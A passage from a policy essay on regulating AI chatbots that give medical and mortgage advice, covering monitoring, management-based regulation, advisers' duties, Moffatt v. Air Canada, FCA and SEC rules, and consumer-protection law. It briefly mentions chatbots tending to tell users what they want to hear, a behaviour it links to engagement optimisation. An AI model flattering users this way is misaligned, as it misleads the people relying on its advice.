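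Repeated benchmarking is the cheapest kind of monitoring. The company reruns the original tests on a schedule and after every change, so it can catch a new version of the model that misses more heart attacks. It can't catch a change in the users. Suppose the chatbot fails in 1% of conversations with people under 60 and 4% with older people. If the share of older users rises from 20% to 60%, perhaps because an insurer starts to offer the chatbot to its members, the overall failure rate rises from

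0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%

to

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 4% = 2.8%

The benchmark score stays the same because neither the model nor the test cases have changed. The FDA therefore also suggests monitoring for such drift in real use.

Independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations. If they read 500 at random from a month with 100 dangerous replies in 100,000 conversations, they have a 61% chance of finding none. They would find more if software first flagged suspicious conversations. If it flagged 2,000 that included 80 of the 100 dangerous replies, a random 500 of those conversations would contain about 20 dangerous replies. The clinicians should still read some unflagged conversations to learn what the software misses. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of the monitoring, but an agent built on the same model as the chatbot might miss the same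 symptoms.

Incident reports from patients, families and doctors can reveal failures that neither testers nor reviewers were looking for. But they are a poor measure of how common those failures are, because many go unreported. If the man dies at home, his family may not know that he had asked a chatbot. According to MedTech Dive, when the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies preferred the existing rules.

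Reading conversations intrudes on users' privacy. The man may have mentioned cocaine, a panic attack or an affair, and a reviewer may need exactly those details to judge the advice. Deleting his name would help, but the remaining details might still identify him. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* advises hospitals that supply patient data to check that their consent forms cover later uses. Federal health privacy law generally doesn't cover a company whose chatbot people use on their own, so those users may have less protection than hospital patients.

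The company could ask users for permission, but those who agree may have different problems from those who refuse. It could also delete conversations quickly, but a complaint might then arrive after the evidence was gone. Monitoring can also make the advice worse. If the man knows that a stranger may read his messages, he may not mention the cocaine, which can cause a heart attack. A sensible compromise would be for the company to screen all conversations with software, show clinicians only a small sample, and tell users plainly that it does this.

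### Requiring firms to manage their own risks

A regulator could also require companies to run a risk-management system instead of setting tests for them. Coglianese and Crum argue for this in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They say that fixed standards need a fairly stable set of products with well-understood problems, but AI systems differ greatly, change quickly and have too many uses for a regulator to map in advance.

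Under management-based regulation, a company must identify how its product could cause harm, make a plan to reduce that harm, carry it out, check the results and revise the plan. It must also document each step, and regulators or outside auditors may inspect the records. The chest-pain company, for example, would have to find out for itself that older users fail to mention arm pain, and then show what it had done about it. The EU's AI Act requires a continuous process like this for high-risk systems, and Colorado's repealed 2024 act included similar duties.

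Coglianese and Crum accept some fixed rules, including performance tests for narrow tasks, such as braking in a car, and specific rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis line's details to someone who asks about self-harm. They expect performance tests to be harder to apply to generative models because people use them for so many things. This argument is stronger against a single exam for all chatbots than against an exam that tests only advice about chest pain.

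They also cite evidence from other industries. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness declined after regulators required food producers to adopt safety plans. But in both cases somebody could measure the result. An inspector who doubts a juice company's plan can test the juice for bacteria, but one checking a mortgage chatbot might not learn whether users should have waited a year before taking out a mortgage, even after reading a thousand conversations.

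Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that companies may comply only superficially, producing plans that have little effect, so some form of auditing is necessary. They also argue against fixed performance standards on the grounds that AI outputs are difficult to monitor from outside. The same difficulty weakens their proposal, because an auditor who can't judge the advice can only check that the company held its meetings and filed its reports.

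Competency tests could supply some of the missing evidence. A regulator could let the chest-pain company choose its own methods, then test the chatbot on secret cases the company did not help write. If the plan looked excellent but the chatbot missed a fifth of the heart attacks, the regulator would know the plan wasn't working. When advice has no agreed right answer, the tests could at least cover the parts that can be checked, such as whether a mortgage chatbot asks about missed payments.

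### Who can test what

The provider groups' argument that developers are best placed to test these systems is only partly right, because several organisations may be involved and each can see something different. For the chest-pain chatbot, the division might look like this:

| Organisation | What it can test | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | Whether test cases were in the training data, and how a new version differs from the old one | The chatbot's instructions, its users and what happens to them |
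| Manufacturer of the chatbot | The finished product on chest-pain cases, and samples of real conversations | The training data, and changes that the model's developer doesn't announce |
| Hospital that offers it to patients | Whether the advice suits local services, and whether patients arrive too late or without need | Failures too rare to appear among its own patients |

The FDA would hold the manufacturer responsible for showing that the finished device is safe, even though the manufacturer can't inspect the model it rents. The agency has therefore suggested voluntary master files. The model's developer would give the FDA confidential information about its training data, known failures in health care, safeguards and plans for announcing updates, and manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative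 AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA how it makes its capsules without telling the drug companies that use them.

Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to submit one. A developer with many customers outside medicine might not do so unless manufacturers refused to rent a model without a file. Even if a developer did submit a file, it could not replace the manufacturer's own tests, because a model, unlike a capsule, can behave quite differently when another company gives it different instructions.

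Hospitals can find out what happened to their patients, but a small hospital may not have anyone who can test software. The American Hospital Association has suggested that the FDA could simplify clearance for manufacturers that submit detailed plans for monitoring their AI devices after release, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The most practical arrangement would be for hospitals to send outcomes and complaints to the manufacturer, which would combine reports from different hospitals and look for patterns. The manufacturer would then need a contract requiring the model's developer to announce changes and keep the old version available until the new one has passed testing.

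A lender that builds its own page-writing system on a rented model is both the manufacturer and the hospital, so it has little excuse for not testing the finished system. But it can't inspect the training data, and bank regulators have no equivalent of the FDA's master files. The company behind the chatbot on the applicant's phone often also develops the model, so it can run nearly all the tests in the first two rows of the table. However, it rarely learns what happened to the people it advised.

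## Duties that apply to human advisers

Human mortgage brokers don't learn what happened to every client either, and nobody tests their advice before a client hears it. Legislators and courts instead impose duties on advisers, and those who breach them may lose their licences or have to pay compensation. Because these duties concern the advice itself, they could in principle apply to the chatbot on the applicant's phone, which laws about automated decisions mostly don't cover.

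### Five duties

| Duty | What it requires | A reply to the applicant that would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | The skill and attention of a reasonably competent adviser | It calculates what she can borrow from an income of $48,000, although she typed $84,000 |
| Suitability | Learning enough about the client to recommend only what suits them | It recommends a loan whose payments jump after two years, without asking whether she could afford them |
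| Loyalty | Putting the client's interests first, and avoiding or disclosing conflicts | It recommends a lender that pays the supplier for referrals and mentions neither the payment nor a cheaper rival |
| No misrepresentation | Making no false or misleading statement on which the client reasonably relies | It says a lender accepts one year of freelance earnings when that lender requires two |
| No unlicensed practice | Leaving reserved work and titles to licence holders | It claims to be a licensed broker, or takes her application and negotiates her rate |

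An adviser can satisfy one of these duties and break another. A broker who carefully finds two suitable loans is still disloyal if they choose which one to recommend because of a hidden commission, and someone who gives advice without a licence can break the law even if the advice is excellent. Careful advice can still lead to a bad result. If competent brokers would disagree about whether the applicant should wait a year, a broker could give either answer without being careless.

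The duties also differ in whom they bind. An American loan officer normally owes a borrower no loyalty, because the law treats lender and borrower as opposite sides of a bargain. California makes mortgage brokers fiduciaries, who must put the borrower's interests first. A federal rule bars brokers and loan officers from directing a borrower to a loan because they earn more from it, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest. A friend or newspaper columnist who told the borrower to wait would owe her almost no legal duty. A court would therefore first have to decide which of these people the chatbot resembles.

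The duty of loyalty is likely to matter more as suppliers look for income. In *The Mills Review*, a report to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Sheldon Mills (2026) expects referral arrangements and paid placement to develop in AI tools that financial regulators don't supervise. A supplier can disclose a referral fee in one sentence, but a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is harder to disclose. Consumer Reports attributes that tendency partly to companies optimising for engagement.

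### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling that applies one of these duties to a chatbot concerned a few hundred dollars in airfare. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but the airline did not give the discount retroactively.

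In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, listed what a customer must prove for negligent misrepresentation. The company must have owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and the customer must have reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal found a duty of care in the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. It understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

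Moffatt won C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the discounted price, plus interest and fees. A screenshot proved what the chatbot had written. The tribunal relied on Moffatt's account of a phone call for the size of the discount. Air Canada could easily have supplied the real figure but didn't, so the tribunal inferred that the figure wouldn't have helped the airline.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was not a court decision, as Business Law Today points out. Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The case is weak evidence about generative AI because the airline never explained how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it weeks before ChatGPT's release. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, since a company chooses what to put on its website.

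The same reasoning would apply to a lender's own chatbot. Suppose it tells the applicant that her 6% interest rate is guaranteed for 90 days when the guarantee lasts only 60. She misses the deadline and has to borrow her $320,000 at 6.5%. On a 30-year loan, her monthly payment is $2,023 instead of $1,919, so she can show a loss of $104 a month. If a general-purpose chatbot tells her to wait a year, she has a much weaker claim, because the advice is an opinion, nobody knows what loan she would otherwise have had, and the chatbot's supplier didn't sell her a mortgage.

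### Investment advice in the United States and Britain

American investment law already applies these duties to software. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, advisers owe their clients care and loyalty, and in 2017 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on how automated "robo-advisers" could meet those duties. Since 2020 a separate SEC rule has required brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary customers when they recommend securities. FINRA, which supervises brokerage firms, reminded them in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as to any other technology. In 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal for special rules on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, but the general duties remain. A regulated firm is therefore still responsible for an unsuitable recommendation when a model wrote it.

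Suppliers of general-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. The 1940 act covers people in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, but it excludes genuine publishers. In Lowe v. SEC (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters that gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that asks for a user's age and savings before recommending a fund looks much less like a newsletter, although its supplier could argue that it sells a general tool. The act wouldn't help the mortgage applicant either way, because an ordinary home loan isn't a security.

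Mills explains that in Britain only authorised firms may give regulated advice, meaning a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance gives information or narrows the options, usually without making a personal recommendation. Authorised firms can also offer "targeted support", which makes recommendations on pensions and investments to groups of customers with shared characteristics. The FCA (2026) is helping firms test AI versions of targeted support.

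A general-purpose chatbot can make recommendations that are more personal than targeted support. Yet according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA considers such chatbots outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. Regulated firms complain that they can't offer equally personal support. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) disputes the FCA's view that these chatbots' users aren't receiving regulated advice. His doubt is reasonable, because a test based on what a tool was built for gives suppliers a reason to keep their products general. The strongest reason for the FCA's caution is that only about 9% of British consumers receive traditional regulated advice, and requiring authorisation might leave many of the others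 without any advice.

In an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% wrongly thought AI-generated financial information was regulated. FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* reports that 32% wrongly expected official schemes to compensate them if AI advice lost them money. In October 2026 the FCA asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". These might correct such mistakes, but they wouldn't compensate anyone for losses. Human advisers, by contrast, carry professional indemnity insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026).

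Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models, including their use for mortgages and debt, within three to six months. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) lists three possible results: amended guidance, a request to the government to change what the FCA regulates, or no change. The request looks unlikely for now, since an FCA official said in October that the regulator would not advocate new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

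### State laws on therapy and professional titles

American states have regulated AI advisers most heavily in therapy. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada's 2025 law bars suppliers from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care and from programming it to do so. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, limits what suppliers do with users' data, and offers a legal defence to suppliers that file and follow a safety policy.

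California took a narrower approach. Since January 2026 it has banned AI systems from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a health care licence. Colorado's new chatbot law extends a similar idea to other licensed professions.

Bans on claiming a professional title are easy to enforce, because an investigator can ask a chatbot whether it is a licensed therapist and save the answer. But a supplier can comply by deleting the claim and leaving the advice unchanged. A ban on the service itself, as in Illinois, covers more, but it can take help away from people who can't afford a therapist. It is also hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody sells as therapy. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and a supplier might try to use that exemption for a long conversation with a distressed user.

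A ban on titles would stop the chatbot from calling itself the mortgage applicant's broker. Federal law restricts the work as well as the title, allowing only licensed or registered people to take mortgage applications and negotiate terms for pay. The chatbot does neither when it tells her to wait a year.

### Unfair, deceptive and abusive practices

Consumer law applies whether or not an adviser needs a licence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices, which lawyers shorten to UDAP, in most kinds of business. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 repeats the ban for consumer finance and adds abusive practices. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, set out the tests:

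- A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably, about something material.
- It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.
- It is abusive if it materially interferes with consumers' understanding of a product's terms, or takes unreasonable advantage of their lack of understanding, their inability to protect themselves or their reasonable reliance on the provider.

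Gillis and colleagues argue that a model's plausible but false answers can be deceptive. In their example, a mortgage servicer's chatbot that misstates repayment terms might also be abusive, because it exploits the borrower's reliance. They add that if a model gives more misleading answers to one protected group, the same evidence could support claims of both discrimination and deception, even if no one was denied a loan. Their simulations cover only predictive lending models, so their claims about generated advice rest on legal reasoning.

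The argument is strong for false statements but weaker for the gaps in salary advice that Born and colleagues measured. Telling a woman to ask for parental leave isn't false. That advice could still be deceptive if the supplier had advertised advice based only on each user's qualifications, because a paired test would show that the advertisement was untrue. Otherwise, she would have to argue that the practice was unfair. She couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, since she never sees what the chatbot tells men. But lawyers dispute whether unfairness covers discrimination. The FTC used it that way against a car dealer in 2022, but a federal court struck down a similar CFPB policy in 2023, and the bureau dropped its appeal in 2025.

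Because federal agencies are retreating, Gillis and colleagues expect state law to matter most. Every state has its own UDAP statute, and many let winning consumers recover their lawyers' fees. Seven states exempt most lenders and creditors, and this exemption could cover a lender's chatbot but probably not a technology company's.

### A prominent disclaimer

Suppose the chatbot displays a notice in large type above every reply: "This is not financial advice. I can make mistakes, so check anything important." The chatbot then tells the applicant that a lender accepts one year of freelance earnings. The lender actually requires two, and she loses a $600 fee. The statement was false and material, so a deception claim would depend on whether it was reasonable for her to believe it.

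Gillis and colleagues doubt that disclaimers remove liability. They cite FTC guidance that pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message, and a 2022 case in which a court refused to let the fuel-card company FleetCor rely on "tiny, inscrutable print". But this notice is large and clear, so the FleetCor case doesn't settle whether it removes liability. Suppliers can also cite Walters v. OpenAI, a 2025 decision by a Georgia court. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement, and OpenAI won the resulting defamation case partly because of its warnings. But the journalist hadn't believed the reply, whereas the applicant acted on hers.

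The notice's content should matter more than its size. If a user is warned that the chatbot hasn't seen this lender's current rules, she knows what to check and could do so in a few minutes. A general warning such as "I can make mistakes" applies equally to every sentence, so she would have to repeat all the research she had asked the chatbot to do. That warning is even less convincing if the supplier advertises the chatbot as a reliable guide to money. No disclaimer helps a user detect unequal advice, because every fact she checks may be correct.

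### Regulating uses and consequences

UDAP law and the advisers' duties apply regardless of how a system works. Wang and Barocas recommend this approach because rules about a particular technology become outdated, cover some harmless systems while missing some harmful ones, and let companies avoid them by changing technique. In their example, European rules on genetically modified crops targeted one method of altering DNA, so seed producers switched to inducing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, which may be no safer. Firms could similarly avoid the federal guidance on bank models by using generative AI, which the guidance excludes, but a duty to give suitable advice would apply whichever model they chose.

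Wang and Barocas would still allow technical rules, such as thresholds based on computing power, if three conditions hold: rules about uses are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits exceed the harms. They have in mind dangers such as help with biological weapons, where punishment afterwards would come too late. Bad mortgage advice can be very costly, but courts can order compensation for it, so it doesn't seem to meet these conditions.

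They also advise regulators to identify the practical barriers that already prevent harm and ask whether AI removes them. In mortgage advice, one such barrier is the broker's limited time. A broker who has 200 clients a year and gives costly false information to 1 in 500 would harm one person every two and a half years. A chatbot with the same error rate that has a million mortgage conversations a year would harm 2,000 people in that year.

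### Claims that nobody brings

If each of those 2,000 people loses $650, the total loss is $1.3 million. But many won't notice, and others won't think $650 is worth a lawsuit. If 1 in 50 claims successfully, the supplier pays

40 × $650 = $26,000

which may be less than the cost of fixing the error. Individual claims therefore give the supplier too little reason to fix it. Class actions could help, but suppliers' terms often require each user to go to arbitration alone.

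A state attorney general can act without waiting for a victim, by asking the chatbot the same question 1,000 times, counting the false answers and seeking penalties based on the harm to all users. Repeating an error to many users increases the harm, but also makes the error easier to prove and correct. After Moffatt complained, Air Canada said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, whereas no one can correct every human adviser at once. A regulator could also require the supplier to notify other users who had received the same false statement, much as a carmaker recalls a faulty part.

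An applicant with a claim of her own needs records. A screenshot may be enough to prove a false statement, but not to show why the chatbot made it or whether the supplier was careless. For that she would need:

- the whole conversation, with any stored memories and retrieved documents that the software added to it
- the date, the model version, its settings and the supplier's standing instructions
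- the disclaimers on her screen at the time
- any payment the supplier received for recommending a lender

An expert could then rerun the conversation 100 times. If the false statement appeared in 60 replies, the supplier could hardly call it a rare error. If it appeared in only one, the applicant would struggle to prove carelessness, although she might still have a claim under a consumer law that doesn't require such proof.

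Keeping every conversation for years would endanger users' privacy. Instead, the supplier could give each user a downloadable record and keep only its hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing one letter of the record would change the code, so a court could check that the user's copy was genuine even after the supplier had deleted its own. The supplier would also have to keep old model versions and instructions, but one copy of each would serve all users. If the supplier destroyed them, a court could draw an adverse inference, as the tribunal did against Air Canada.

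### Whether the supplier owes the user a duty

Even with perfect records, a negligence claim fails if the supplier owed the applicant no duty of care. Courts are cautious about imposing such duties for purely financial losses, and the applicant may not have paid for the chatbot. Wang and Barocas explain that liability usually depends on foreseeable harm, which is why telephone makers aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. A developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model.

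This defence is much weaker for the company that runs the chatbot. The company knows that people ask about mortgages, and its product, unlike a telephone, writes the answer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a negligence claim over a 14-year-old user's death to proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. The case involved physical harm, for which courts recognise duties more readily. The parties later settled. UDAP law avoids much of the difficulty because an enforcer has to show a prohibited practice rather than a special relationship with one user.

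If a lender adapts a model it rents from a developer, the applicant can sue the lender, but the lender may have trouble recovering the damages from the developer. Under American product law, a component's supplier is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier substantially helped to integrate it. Wang and Barocas point out that adapting a model changes it, so the component is hard to separate from the finished product. A contract that assigns responsibility for particular errors in advance would be cheaper than litigation.

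Legislators could make the duties depend on what the chatbot does for a user. If it only explains how mortgages work, its supplier would have to take reasonable care that the explanation was accurate. If it recommends a particular loan to someone, the supplier would also have to make sure that the chatbot first asks about the person's income, debts and plans, and would have to disclose any payment from the lender.
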